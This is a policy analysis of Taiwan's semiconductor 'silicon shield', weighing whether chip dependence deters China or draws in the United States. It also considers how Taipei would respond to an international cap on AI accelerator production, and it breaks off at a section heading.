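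The argument has no direct evidence from Beijing behind it. It infers a motive from China's position and from American talk about an AI race. The evidence that Chinese leaders are deterred by losing chips is hardly better, however, and the export controls have strengthened the motive to deny chips to America while weakening the fear of losing them. For AI chips in particular, the fabs are now probably more of a provocation to Beijing than a restraint on it. For the rest of Taiwan's output, the restraint still has some force. (Whether an output cap would make the fabs less of a target is a separate question.)

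### Blockade and smaller pressures

Dependence on Taiwan's chips does less to deter China from actions short of invasion. It could stop ships, cut cables, ban imports or blockade the island. China fired missiles near Taiwan in 2022 while it was buying Taiwanese processors. Chinese ships have also, supposedly by accident, cut both internet cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the mainland.

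A blockade would suit China if it wanted to use the fabs as leverage. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and fabs need a great deal of electricity, so China might be able to slow or stop chip production without damaging the plants. It could then offer to let production resume in exchange for concessions from Taipei or Washington. It could also try to keep chips flowing to Chinese factories while holding up other shipments, though Taiwan would have strong reason to refuse. An automatic trigger for destroying the fabs would probably not help, because Taiwan would be very unlikely to destroy TSMC's plants in response to customs inspections at sea.

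Pham and Scholten accept that the supply network is best at deterring a full invasion. They think it could also discourage a blockade, because a disruption in Taiwan would spread to suppliers and customers in many countries and give all those countries a reason to act against China. But their argument depends on governments saying in advance which actions they would retaliate against and which steps to de-escalate they would reward. Governments have not yet done this in any detail. Gradual pressure would also give each country time to make its own arrangements with Beijing.

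Dependence on Taiwan's chips could help deter an invasion but also make a blockade more useful to China. If the world needs the chips badly enough to fear losing them, the ability to interrupt the supply for a week would give China bargaining power.

### Why peace so far proves little

The fact that China has not attacked Taiwan is very weak evidence that the island's chips deter it. China did not attack in the half-century before 2000 either, when the chips mattered much less. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call its past restraint "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One cause was that China lacked the forces to conquer the island quickly, which gave it a reason not to attack whatever it thought of the chips.

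Even if China could have invaded at any time, 25 years of peace would be weak evidence that the shield works, because war over Taiwan is unlikely enough in any one year that almost every theory predicts peace. Suppose that, without a shield, the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year. The chance of 25 peaceful years is then 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent. If a shield cut the yearly risk in half, the chance would be 0.995²⁵, or about 88 percent. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the shield worked should be only 53 percent confident after those 25 years. If a working shield removed all risk of war, the figure would still be only 56 percent.

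If the chips deter China, China should have become more aggressive as the export controls reduced its access to them after 2022. It did put more pressure on Taiwan in those years. But its military was also growing stronger and Taiwanese voters were rejecting unification more firmly, so we can't isolate the effect of the controls.

The best evidence would be records of Chinese leaders considering an attack and saying why they decided against it. Copeland could base his account of 1941 on what Japan's leaders wrote and said among themselves. The equivalent Chinese records are secret, and they may not mention the shield if it worked so well that no one ever proposed an invasion.

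## Would the United States fight for Taiwan's chips?

American officials talk about Taiwan's chips in public far more than Chinese leaders do, so it is easier to test whether the chips would bring America into a war than whether they deter China. The United States needs the chips badly, but it has mostly responded by trying to get the factories moved. The chips also give it a better reason to prevent a war than to join one.

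### What America would lose

In the most detailed recent estimate, Bloomberg Economics (2026), the financial news company's research arm, calculated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut American GDP by 6.6 percent in the first year. World GDP would fall by 9.6 percent, or about $10.6 trillion. A Bloomberg study published in June put the global loss at more than 8 percent, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026).

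The February model combines a chip shortage, a collapse in trade and a financial panic. Based on 2024 capacity, the economists assumed that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. They also assumed that factories that use chips would cut their output in proportion, since a phone can't be sold without a processor. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips, and fighting would disrupt shipping. Production outside China would then fall by 75 percent for advanced electronics and by 65 percent in other industries that use chips, such as cars.

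The 62 percent is well below the 90 percent that other analysts give for the advanced processors AI needs. Bloomberg Economics doesn't specify a process generation, so it may be counting a wider range of chips. If so, AI companies would lose a larger share of their supply than the 62 percent average. The economists say the American loss could be larger, because they left out Chinese bans on mineral exports and may have understated how far AI shares would fall. Companies with stockpiles, though, could keep operating for a while.

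An older estimate is more pessimistic. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study the loss of Taiwan's chips. The confidential report, which Mickle describes in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, estimated that American output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent. Many big technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses would break down.

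McKinsey's figure for losing the chips alone is larger than Bloomberg's for an entire war, so the two must rest on different assumptions, and one can't be subtracted from the other. That matters because a president deciding whether to intervene would want to know how much worse off America would be if it stayed out. Bloomberg's 6.6 percent doesn't measure this, because it is the cost of a war in which America fights.

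### AI companies without another supplier

The dependence is greatest in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said "No TSMC, no Nvidia," according to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) were expected to invest $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all the AI chips America needs. The US military also has a stake. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

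Benard and Feith (2026) argue in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* that this dependence is a reason to protect the island. David Feith worked on technology and national security in the Trump White House in 2025, and Alexander Benard works for the investment firm Cerberus. They call Taiwan's autonomy a prerequisite for American dominance in AI. In their view, China could hurt the United States by disrupting production or choosing who received the chips, even if it could not run TSMC's plants well.

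American companies have not acted as if they expected to lose access to Taiwan's chips. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move against the island in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open". Yet according to Mickle's sources, the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, which cost over 25 percent more.

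The companies' inaction is weak evidence that they expect the US military to protect their supply. A McKinsey consultant gave Mickle a simpler explanation, which is that executives expect a war to hurt their competitors just as much. Any company that paid extra for American chips would be at a disadvantage every year until a war came.

### Interests older than the chip industry

The United States began protecting Taiwan, at first under a treaty, long before it needed the island's chips. Mickle writes that for decades the American commitment rested on geopolitics, respect for democracy and containing China. Bloomberg Economics adds that allies such as South Korea and Australia would take note if Washington backed down. These interests would remain even if all advanced chips were made in the United States.

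Believers in the shield can reply that these older interests have not won Taiwan a new promise since the treaty ended, and that adding an economic reason might be enough, especially with a president who cares more about trade than about alliances. The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on the president thinking the chips are worth fighting for, and Trump's remarks in 2026 give little sign that he does.

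### Fighting over factories that have already stopped

McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that a war with China would cost far more than the chips are worth. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, published the paper. McCallion cites a 2016 RAND Corporation study, which estimated that a year of severe war, not counting the deaths, would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent.

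A war would also probably stop the fabs. McCallion quotes a 2021 report by a US congressional commission, which warned that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that would take months or years to repair or replace. Bloomberg Economics thinks physical damage to the plants may be unavoidable because many military targets are nearby. China could also cut off their power and water, and engineers might not want to come to work during a siege. American intervention would probably prolong the fighting, which might keep the fabs shut for longer.

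The best answer to McCallion is that the United States would promise to fight in order to prevent a war, and would have to fight only if the promise failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing Taiwan's chips without fighting would cost America 8 percent of a year's GDP, and that fighting and losing them anyway would cost 12 percent. If China has a 10 percent chance of attacking when America makes no promise, the expected loss is 0.8 percent of GDP. If a promise cuts that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.6 percent, even though America would fight if China attacked. With these numbers, the promise is worth making if it brings the chance of an attack below about 6.7 percent.

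But once China has attacked and the fabs have stopped, keeping the promise costs 12 percent and breaking it costs 8. Beijing can calculate this too, so it may not believe a promise that rests on chips alone. The promise is credible only if America has another reason to keep it, such as Taiwan's location or the trust of Japan and South Korea, interests that existed before the chips. McCallion also doubts that a firmer promise would make an attack less likely, because China might strike before America had built up its forces.

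His argument is weaker against a blockade. If China stopped ships without bombing the island, the fabs would still be standing, and reopening the sea lanes could restore production within weeks or months. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would cut output of advanced electronics by 60 percent, so America would have a reason to intervene and a chance of restoring the supply. But trying to break the blockade could start the larger war.

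McCallion would rather ease tensions with Beijing and use the time to build chip plants elsewhere. An industry study he cites estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and cost at least $350 billion, about a seventh of the loss McKinsey expected for the American economy. The study dates from 2021 and the cost would be higher today, but the comparison helps explain why successive American governments have preferred building factories to committing to defend Taiwan.

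### Joint investment and the "silicon trap"

Those factories might still strengthen the shield. In May 2026 the Stimson Center argued that investment in AI chips by American and Taiwanese companies would tie the two countries' interests more closely together. The center also cited Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. Taiwan has endorsed it in a joint statement with the United States but has not signed the declaration itself.

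A new fab in Phoenix can reduce the American stake in Taiwan by replacing some of the chips that now come from the island. But as long as the fab relies on Taiwanese staff, suppliers and packaging, it also adds to that stake, because its owners, workers and customers would suffer if China took Taiwan. The Stimson Center stresses these new ties and thinks the speed of the AI race will keep America buying mostly from Taiwan for now. It accepts that moving production to America looks counterproductive for the partnership.

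Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) that TSMC's investment could give America a sizeable economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help drag it into a war. He says the investment may come to look like "a large bribe". He thinks protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify war with a nuclear-armed China.

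If losing the chips would cost several percent of GDP, it is hard to call them a secondary interest, as Goldstein does. His point about nuclear weapons is stronger. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither side would use them or strike the other's homeland, so its estimate is for one of the milder wars the two countries could fight.

Goldstein and the Stimson Center may overestimate how much investment in Taiwan would push America to fight. Companies that have invested there would certainly lobby for peace, arms sales and attention from Washington. But many of them also sell to China or manufacture there, and a war would end that business. Apple, for example, would lose its processors if Taiwan fell, but a war between America and China would immediately cost it most of its assembly plants.

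### What Arizona still can't do

How much TSMC's Arizona fabs weaken the American motive to fight for Taiwan depends on what they can make without Taiwan's help. One of the six planned fabs was operating in May 2026, according to the Stimson Center. TSMC has since planned more, but several production steps still depend on Taiwan.

| Step | What still depends on Taiwan | Until when |
| --- | --- | --- |
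| Newest processes | TSMC starts them in Taiwan | the planned A14 process could leave around 2034 under a strict N-2 rule |
| Advanced packaging | Arizona's AI dies cross the Pacific to be joined to memory | at least 2028, when the packaging firm Amkor expects to start production in Arizona |
| Skilled staff | Phoenix relies on about 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other employees | some years, while American universities train replacements |
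| The wider cluster | packaging bases, testing, materials and specialist engineers | more than a decade, according to Benard and Feith |

The staff figure comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which counted seven direct flights a week between Taipei and Phoenix. The most important date is probably when Arizona can package AI chips in large numbers. Until then, a fab there adds little to what America could make on its own after losing Taiwan. One Amkor plant won't change this immediately, since Taiwan will still have most of the world's capacity for packaging AI chips.

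After that, the American motive to fight should weaken, perhaps faster than the share of American-made chips rises. Suppose America uses 100 units of advanced chips and can make and package 40 of them at home, the share the Trump administration is aiming for. If Taiwan's supply stopped, the government could reserve those 40 for weapons, hospitals, power grids and the most valuable AI work, while people waited longer for new phones and laptops. America would lose 60 percent of its chips but much less than 60 percent of their value, which a president could accept more easily than the loss of nearly all of them.

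Those 40 units would also ease Commerce Secretary Lutnick's worry that America could not fight a war that cut off its chips. American plants would make a long war for Taiwan easier to fight but remove one reason to fight it. In a short war, losing that reason would probably matter more than having the chips.

The change will be gradual. SEMI, a global chip industry association, expects the United States to have about 10 percent of the world's semiconductor production in 2030, roughly the same as in 2020, because other countries are adding capacity too. That figure covers all kinds of chips, and the American share of advanced ones should rise more. Even so, Taiwan will probably remain the main source of America's AI accelerators until about the end of the decade.

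### What Trump and his officials have said

In 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of being prepared to "fight and win". Dobell (2026) points out in *What a Taiwan war would mean* that Hegseth was silent on Taiwan in 2026. During his 2024 campaign, Trump suggested that Taiwan should pay for its defence as if buying insurance. Back in office, he returned to strategic ambiguity. But according to Mickle's sources, he told Huang early in 2025 that making chips in Taiwan was risky and that he planned to put tariffs on chips made there.

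Trump spoke more freely after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Xi had warned him of "clashes and even conflicts" if the two countries mishandled Taiwan. Xi also asked him a question, apparently about whether America would defend the island, and Trump said he replied, "I don't talk about it," according to 2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi's China-Taiwan Question* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there would be "repercussions", apparently if China used force.

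Trump told Fox News that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to the Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). He said that Taiwan was 59 miles from China (it is about 100) and 9,500 miles from America, which he called "a little bit of a difficult problem". He also complained that "they stole our chip industry", according to Mediaite's *Trump Attacks Taiwan in Wild Fox News Exchange*.

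Trump's most quoted remark was that he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". In Senate Democrats' *Transcript Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026), he says this right after saying he doesn't want "somebody" to go independent, so he was talking about a war that Taiwan had provoked. The remark shows much less about how he would respond to an unprovoked invasion. He also said twice that American policy had not changed. Asked whether people in Taiwan should feel more or less secure after the summit, he answered "neutral".

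Trump said he wanted everyone making chips in Taiwan to come to America, and he expected the United States to have 40 to 50 percent of the world's chip business by the end of his term. "That's going to solve your problem," he added. On the flight home, a reporter asked about Xi's warning of a conflict. "I think we'll be fine," Trump said, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2026).

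Trump gave Taiwan less attention at the two later summits. After Xi visited the White House in September, Trump said they hadn't spent much time on the island, and the official fact sheet did not mention it directly (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged him to do "the right thing" over Taiwan and warned of "great turbulence" (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026). China's state news agency then said Trump had told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). Earlier administrations used the same wording, but Xi has been pressing for the stronger "oppose".

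American actions have been steadier than Trump's comments. In December 2025 his administration approved a separate $11 billion arms sale. In the summer of 2026 the American office in Taipei published a photograph of the American and Taiwanese coast guards on a joint patrol, a rare public sign of direct cooperation. But arms sales had stalled again by November, according to *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026).

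### Chips among the official reasons

The Taiwan Relations Act does not name advanced chips as a reason for supporting the island, because Congress passed it eight years before TSMC was founded. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 gave Taiwan's dominance of chipmaking as part of the reason for paying attention to the island, but put more weight on its location between Northeast and Southeast Asia.

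Other officials have used the economic danger to argue that Taiwan matters. In January 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at Davos that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". In September Raymond Greene, the de facto US ambassador in Taipei, said that a conflict could do more economic damage than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

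These warnings give Washington a reason to deter China, but an equally good reason to build plants in Arizona. Bessent described Taiwan's share of advanced chips as the biggest "single point" of failure in the world economy, and the usual remedy for that is a second supplier. Neither he nor Greene said in those remarks that the United States would go to war to protect the chip supply.

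## How Taipei would probably judge an output cap

There is no known case of a government asking Taiwan for an output cap, so any account of its answer is an inference from what its leaders have said and done. The simplest inference has three steps:

1. Taiwan is safe because the world depends on its chips.
2. A cap would make the world depend on them less.
3. A cap would therefore endanger Taiwan, so Taipei should refuse it.

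Taiwanese officials rarely state the first step this directly, but they rely on it. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu told reporters how supporting Taiwan serves American interests. He mentioned arms sales and "allowing Taiwan's semiconductor industry to continue contributing to the world", according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Because Taiwan's government cites its chips when it asks for weapons, it has a reason to dislike a limit on chips. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Taiwan should also make itself indispensable to AI infrastructure, because a shield needs constant reinforcement.

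The second step is the weak one, because dependence on Taiwan is determined by its market share and how hard it is to replace, as well as by how much it produces. Some caps would leave Taiwan about as hard to replace as it is now, while others would let competitors take its place.

### Ninety units out of a hundred

Suppose the world makes 100 units of AI accelerators a year and fabs in Taiwan make 90 of them. The table shows what three kinds of limit would do.

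| Limit | Taiwan | Everyone else | World | Taiwan's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Every producer halves its output | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |
| Taiwan alone is capped at 50, and others grow to 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| All production stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The argument from doctrine fails if everyone halves output, because Taiwan's share would stay the same. A war that stopped Taiwan's fabs would still deprive the world of nine tenths of its new accelerators.

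If Taiwan alone is capped, it makes 50 units instead of 45, but half the world's supply would remain if its fabs were lost. Anyone who measured the shield by Taiwan's output would prefer this deal, even though it weakens the shield more.

A quota for each company could do similar damage less visibly. Suppose TSMC's Arizona plants have grown to make 30 units of chips, and an agreement limits the company to 50 worldwide. TSMC would want to keep Arizona busy to avoid tariffs and stay on good terms with the White House. That would leave 20 units for Taiwan, or 40 percent of the company's total, without anyone breaking the agreement. Taipei would therefore want quotas set by location rather than by company.

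If production of AI accelerators stopped altogether, the shield would depend on Taiwan's other leading-edge chips, such as the processors in phones and laptops. Those chips are still a substantial business. Smartphones have historically used far more advanced wafer capacity than AI chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). A ban on AI accelerators would return Taiwan roughly to its position before ChatGPT set off the AI boom in late 2022, except that factories in Arizona can now make advanced chips too.

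### Idle fabs and chips already in use

Even an equal cut would make Taiwan somewhat easier to replace, because it would leave foreign fabs with spare capacity. In the example, foreign fabs that could make 10 units now make 5. If Taiwan's supply stopped, they could go back to making 10, a fifth of the 50 units the world had been getting under the cap. Without a cap, they could have covered only a tenth of normal supply.

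The effect is small as long as there is little idle capacity. But suppose the new plants in Arizona open anyway, and foreign fabs could make 50 units while the agreement limits them to 5. Taiwan's share of output would still be 90 percent, but the foreign fabs would have enough idle capacity to replace everything Taiwan was making.

The world now has almost no spare capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have run near or above full capacity since late 2025, and that building another fab takes two to four years or longer. Restarting an idle fab would probably be quicker, provided its owner had kept the machines and staff. The shortage of fabs is therefore part of what protects Taiwan today, and a cap on output would end that shortage by leaving some fabs idle. Taipei would have reason to ask for limits on new fabs as well, even though it keeps promising more capacity at home.

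Chips that are already installed also weaken the shield, and a cap makes them matter more. According to CNAS, production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year. Suppose it has tripled annually to reach 100 units this year. The world's data centres then hold about 150 units in all (100 plus 33 plus 11, and so on). The next year might go like this:

| | With Taiwan's chips | Without them | Loss |
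| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap, production triples to 300 | 450 installed | 180 installed | 60% |
| World production capped at 50 | 200 installed | 155 installed | 22.5% |

Taiwan makes 90 percent of the new chips in both rows, but under the cap the world has far fewer new chips to lose. This is probably the best argument that even a perfectly fair cap would weaken the shield. The argument becomes less persuasive over time, because accelerators wear out or become obsolete, and within several years the world would need new ones just to maintain its computing capacity.

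An agreement might also reduce America's need for new chips by slowing the AI race. Washington wants next year's accelerators partly because it fears that China will otherwise get ahead. If inspectors could show that both countries were holding back, losing Taiwan's fabs would be less frightening, and an American president would have less reason to fight for them.

### What earlier cases suggest

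Taipei's past conduct gives some guidance, though none of the cases closely matches a cap.

| Case | Who asked | Did output at home fall? | Offer to Taiwan | Could Taiwan refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving chipmaking to America, 2025–26 | United States | No, it grew | Lower tariffs, duty-free quotas | In part |
| Ending sales to Huawei, 2020 | United States | No, other customers took the capacity | None | Hardly, since TSMC needed American tools |
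| Blacklisting Huawei and SMIC, drafting smuggling penalties, 2025–26 | Mainly the United States | No | None directly, but tariff talks were under way | To some degree |
| Restricting chips to South Africa, 2025 | No one | No | Talks, after Taiwan made the threat | It was Taiwan's own idea |
| Ending the nuclear weapons programme, 1988 | United States | The programme ended | Continued American support, no promise to fight | Only by risking that support |

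Taipei has made concessions on who may buy its chips and on what its companies build abroad, but no one has tested whether it would concede on how many chips Taiwan makes at home. The nuclear case is the only one in which it gave up the asset itself.

A cap would combine the hardest features of these cases. Output at home would fall, refusing might be dangerous, and none of the published proposals offers Taiwan a defence commitment. China would also be one of the governments making the request, which it was not in any of the five cases.

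Taipei would probably avoid accepting or rejecting a cap at first, judging by how it has negotiated since 2025. It rejected a fifty-fifty split of chipmaking but agreed to a large investment deal within months, and it promised a law against smuggling but then moved slowly. Ministers might say publicly that domestic capacity will keep growing, agree to register and track AI chips, and postpone discussing a cap until they knew what other producers would accept. This is a guess based on two negotiations in which Washington wanted more from Taiwan's industry, whereas a cap would limit its output.

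### A bargain over Taiwan's head

Even if Taipei got a fair quota, it could still fear what Washington had promised Beijing in exchange. American allies were already worried before the September summit that President Trump might soften his support for Taiwan in return for an economic win, according to The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Two senior lawmakers in Japan's ruling party said their biggest fear was that he would do it for Chinese promises to buy American goods. For an AI treaty, Trump would need more from Xi than orders for goods, so Xi could ask for more in return. He might ask Trump to cancel the pending $14 billion arms package or to say that America opposes Taiwanese independence.

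Washington and Beijing now have a forum where such talks could begin, but Taiwan's government is not part of it. At the September summit they set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe exchanging views on risks and benefits, a much smaller step than limiting chip production.

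A bargain might also include a Chinese promise of restraint that Taiwan could not rely on. Trump has said that Xi personally assured him China will not attack Taiwan while Trump is in office. Xi made that promise to Trump, not to Taiwan, and it would expire when Trump's term ends in January 2029. If a ten-year chip agreement came with a similar promise, Taiwan would still be limiting its output long after the promise expired.

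So far the summits have gone better than Taipei feared. Wang Hung-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told reporters after the Washington meeting that much of what people had dreaded did not happen. In November the Taiwanese government said the island was not the focus of the Shenzhen talks, according to Outlook India, though Xi did raise it. Another Taiwanese academic told Wu and Lai that the Trump administration does not see Taiwan as a core issue between the two powers. That could mean Trump has little interest in trading Taiwan away, or that he would do so for little in return.

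A grand bargain on chips also looks distant. New American restrictions on AI chips were straining the truce with China in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Inspectors who answer to Beijing

In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues give special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, so China would not have to trust a neutral body. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to AI chips at first, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

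Taipei would probably worry about security and sovereignty as well as trade secrets. Chinese officials who regularly visited a fab could learn where its power and water come in and which engineers it can't do without, which would help in a blockade or a sabotage campaign. Their presence would also give Beijing an official role on an island it has never governed.

Enforcement could be even worse for Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions against countries that need a stronger push to join, and propose that members disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary. As a founding member, China could accuse a Taiwanese fab of secretly exceeding its quota and present a naval inspection of cargo leaving Taiwan as treaty enforcement. Washington could object, but the dispute would be about whether Taiwan had violated the treaty rather than Chinese aggression.

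### A pause that rivals outlast

TSMC stays ahead partly by making huge numbers of chips and learning from the ones that fail. At half the volume, it would learn more slowly and have less money to develop its next manufacturing process, so Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC could catch up more easily.

A five-year cap starting in 2027 would end in 2032. By then, factories in Arizona should be packaging AI chips in large numbers, and China might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Taiwan could keep its 90 percent share for all five years and then return to an open market in which the United States and China needed it less. A halt like the one MIRI proposes could last for decades.

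Some of this will happen anyway, since America and China are already trying to replace Taiwan's chips. A cap might even slow those efforts if it also restricted new fabs and sales of chipmaking machines. It would endanger Taiwan if it limited output but left everyone free to build fabs and do research. The N-2 rule would help a little, because a freeze in Taiwan would also freeze TSMC's Arizona fabs, but it would not bind Taiwan's competitors.

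### The money at stake

Taipei would also have an ordinary economic reason to refuse. Taiwan exported $96.76 billion of goods in October 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). Integrated circuits made up $31.17 billion of that, or 32 percent. Information, communications and audiovisual products, which include AI servers, made up another $47.6 billion.

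Not all of those chips and servers are for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Taiwan's exports depend on AI accelerators and that a cap cuts that half by 50 percent. At unchanged prices, monthly exports would fall by a quarter, to about $73 billion. That is still well above the roughly $61 billion of October 2025, but the drop would be a severe shock because companies have built plants and hired people for the higher level. GDP would fall by less than exports because Taiwanese servers contain a lot of imported parts.

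Growth depends heavily on the same demand. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, which would be the fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). In 2025, exports minus imports contributed 6.66 of the 8.68 percentage points of growth, according to Taiwan's central bank, the CBC.

The pattern changed in 2026. In the third quarter, net foreign demand contributed 4.84 points of the 14.39 percent growth and investment contributed 6.41, according to *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元* (黃, 2026). Much of the investment serves the export industry, and imports of chipmaking equipment were up 36 percent. (Imported machines count as investment but are subtracted from net exports, so the split makes trade look less important than it is.) A cap would therefore start to hurt the economy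 before it took effect, because TSMC would stop ordering machines for fabs it couldn't fill as soon as it expected a limit.

Officials already treat American policy on AI chips as an economic matter. In February an official at Taiwan's statistics agency said the trade deal with Washington had removed uncertainties for chip companies, according to Focus Taiwan. By November the agency was listing wider American controls on AI exports among the risks to its forecast.

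The worked example offers a way to tell the economic motive from the security one. If prices stay the same, an official who cares only about income should prefer the unfair cap, because Taiwan sells 50 units instead of 45, while one who cares about the shield should prefer the equal cut, because Taiwan keeps 90 percent of the supply. A large enough compensation payment would satisfy the economy ministry but not someone who thinks the fabs prevent a war. In practice the motives overlap, because taxes on the chip industry help pay for Taiwan's weapons.

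### Why a cap might suit Taiwan

If advanced AI has made Taiwan's fabs a target, a cap could make them less of one. Beijing would have less reason to cut off America's supply of chips if it knew that America could not use them to gain a decisive lead. But the cap would reassure Beijing only if Beijing could verify it, which would probably require Taipei to admit Chinese inspectors, the ones it would least like to let in. The effect would also last only as long as the agreement, because Taiwan's idle fabs would become tempting targets if the agreement collapsed.

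A cap might raise prices enough to make up for some of the lost sales. If output halves and the price doubles, revenue stays the same, and a fab that makes fewer wafers spends less on materials. Members of the oil cartel OPEC accept production quotas for this reason. In the chip market, a shortage pushed some memory prices up by more than 600 percent in 2025, CNAS reports, and renting one of Nvidia's H100s cost more in 2026 than it had several years before, though the chip dates from 2023.

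But TSMC might not get the extra money. Nvidia sets the price of its finished accelerators, and TSMC has been reserving capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Governments could also take the gain by auctioning permits to buy or use the chips. And if an agreement banned the largest training runs, demand would fall along with supply, so prices might not double.

### How much power Taipei has to refuse

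The United States could impose much of a cap without Taiwan's agreement. American companies design most of the accelerators that TSMC makes, so Washington could order Nvidia and the others to buy fewer. It could also require a licence for each shipment, as it did with Huawei. South Korea could also limit production by restricting the supply of memory stacks, which every accelerator needs.

In the dispute over Arizona, America's need for Taiwan's chips protected Taiwan, because Washington could not press TSMC too hard without hurting Nvidia and Apple. That protection would be much weaker in a dispute over a cap. An American government that asked for a cap would already have decided to live with fewer AI chips, so Taiwan would gain little by threatening to withhold them. Taiwan could still hold back phone and laptop processors, but that would drive away the customers it hoped to keep.

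Taiwan also depends more on the American market than it used to. The United States took 34 percent of its exports in October, according to 何, while the share going to China and Hong Kong in the first ten months of the year was the lowest in 27 years. Only the United States sells Taiwan weapons on a large scale. The Lowy Institute commentary warns, in a discussion limited to tariffs and investment, that the strength that makes Taiwan important can also be used as leverage against it.

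Taipei has more control over what happens on its own soil. The United States cannot use licence rules to put a Chinese inspector inside a fab in Taiwan or to make the government dismantle one. So Taiwan could probably do little to stop a cut in output but a lot to obstruct inspection, which any agreement between distrustful governments would need. That gives Taiwan something to bargain with, even though the published plans hardly mention it.

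### Terms that would ease or harden resistance

| Issue | Would probably ease resistance | Would probably harden it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who cuts output | Every country, by the same percentage | Taiwan alone, or TSMC as a company |
| Factories abroad | Limits on new and idle capacity | Arizona keeps expanding |
| Which chips | AI accelerators only | All leading-edge chips |
| Inspectors | A neutral body, perhaps with Japanese and Dutch staff | Officials who answer to Beijing |
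| Security | American weapons arrive before the cap starts | Washington freezes arms sales as part of the deal |
| Money | A guaranteed quota and a share of higher prices | A single payment to TSMC's shareholders |
| Duration | A fixed term and a right to leave | No end date |
| Announcement | Washington consults Taipei first | Trump and Xi present a finished text |

The terms on factories abroad and on inspectors probably matter most, because they would determine whether Taiwan was still hard to replace when the cap ended. They would also be hard to get, because the United States would have to give up the Trump administration's targets for American-made chips to accept a limit on the Arizona factories, and China would probably object to a neutral inspectorate that it could not influence.

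Taiwan has good reason to prefer weapons to promises, because Washington can reinterpret or stop repeating a statement of support but can't easily take back missiles already on the island. Asked about the delayed arms package in September, Francois Wu said guarantees would be best if Taiwan could get them, according to AsiaOne. He seemed to doubt that it could, and said the government could only prepare, communicate and make requests for now. A Taiwanese negotiator would probably start talks on chip limits from the same position.

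A right to leave the agreement would reassure Taipei but worry other countries, which would have to watch for Taiwan restarting its fabs at short notice. A compromise might let Taiwan leave only if China attacked or blockaded it, or if another producer broke its quota. Taipei would fear these cases most, though its fabs might not be working if China had attacked or blockaded the island.

Other governments could also lower Taipei's resistance by starting small. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, and Taiwan could begin by reporting how many accelerators it makes, which is close to the export tracking it is already preparing.

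### Why officials may defend the shield even if it is an illusion

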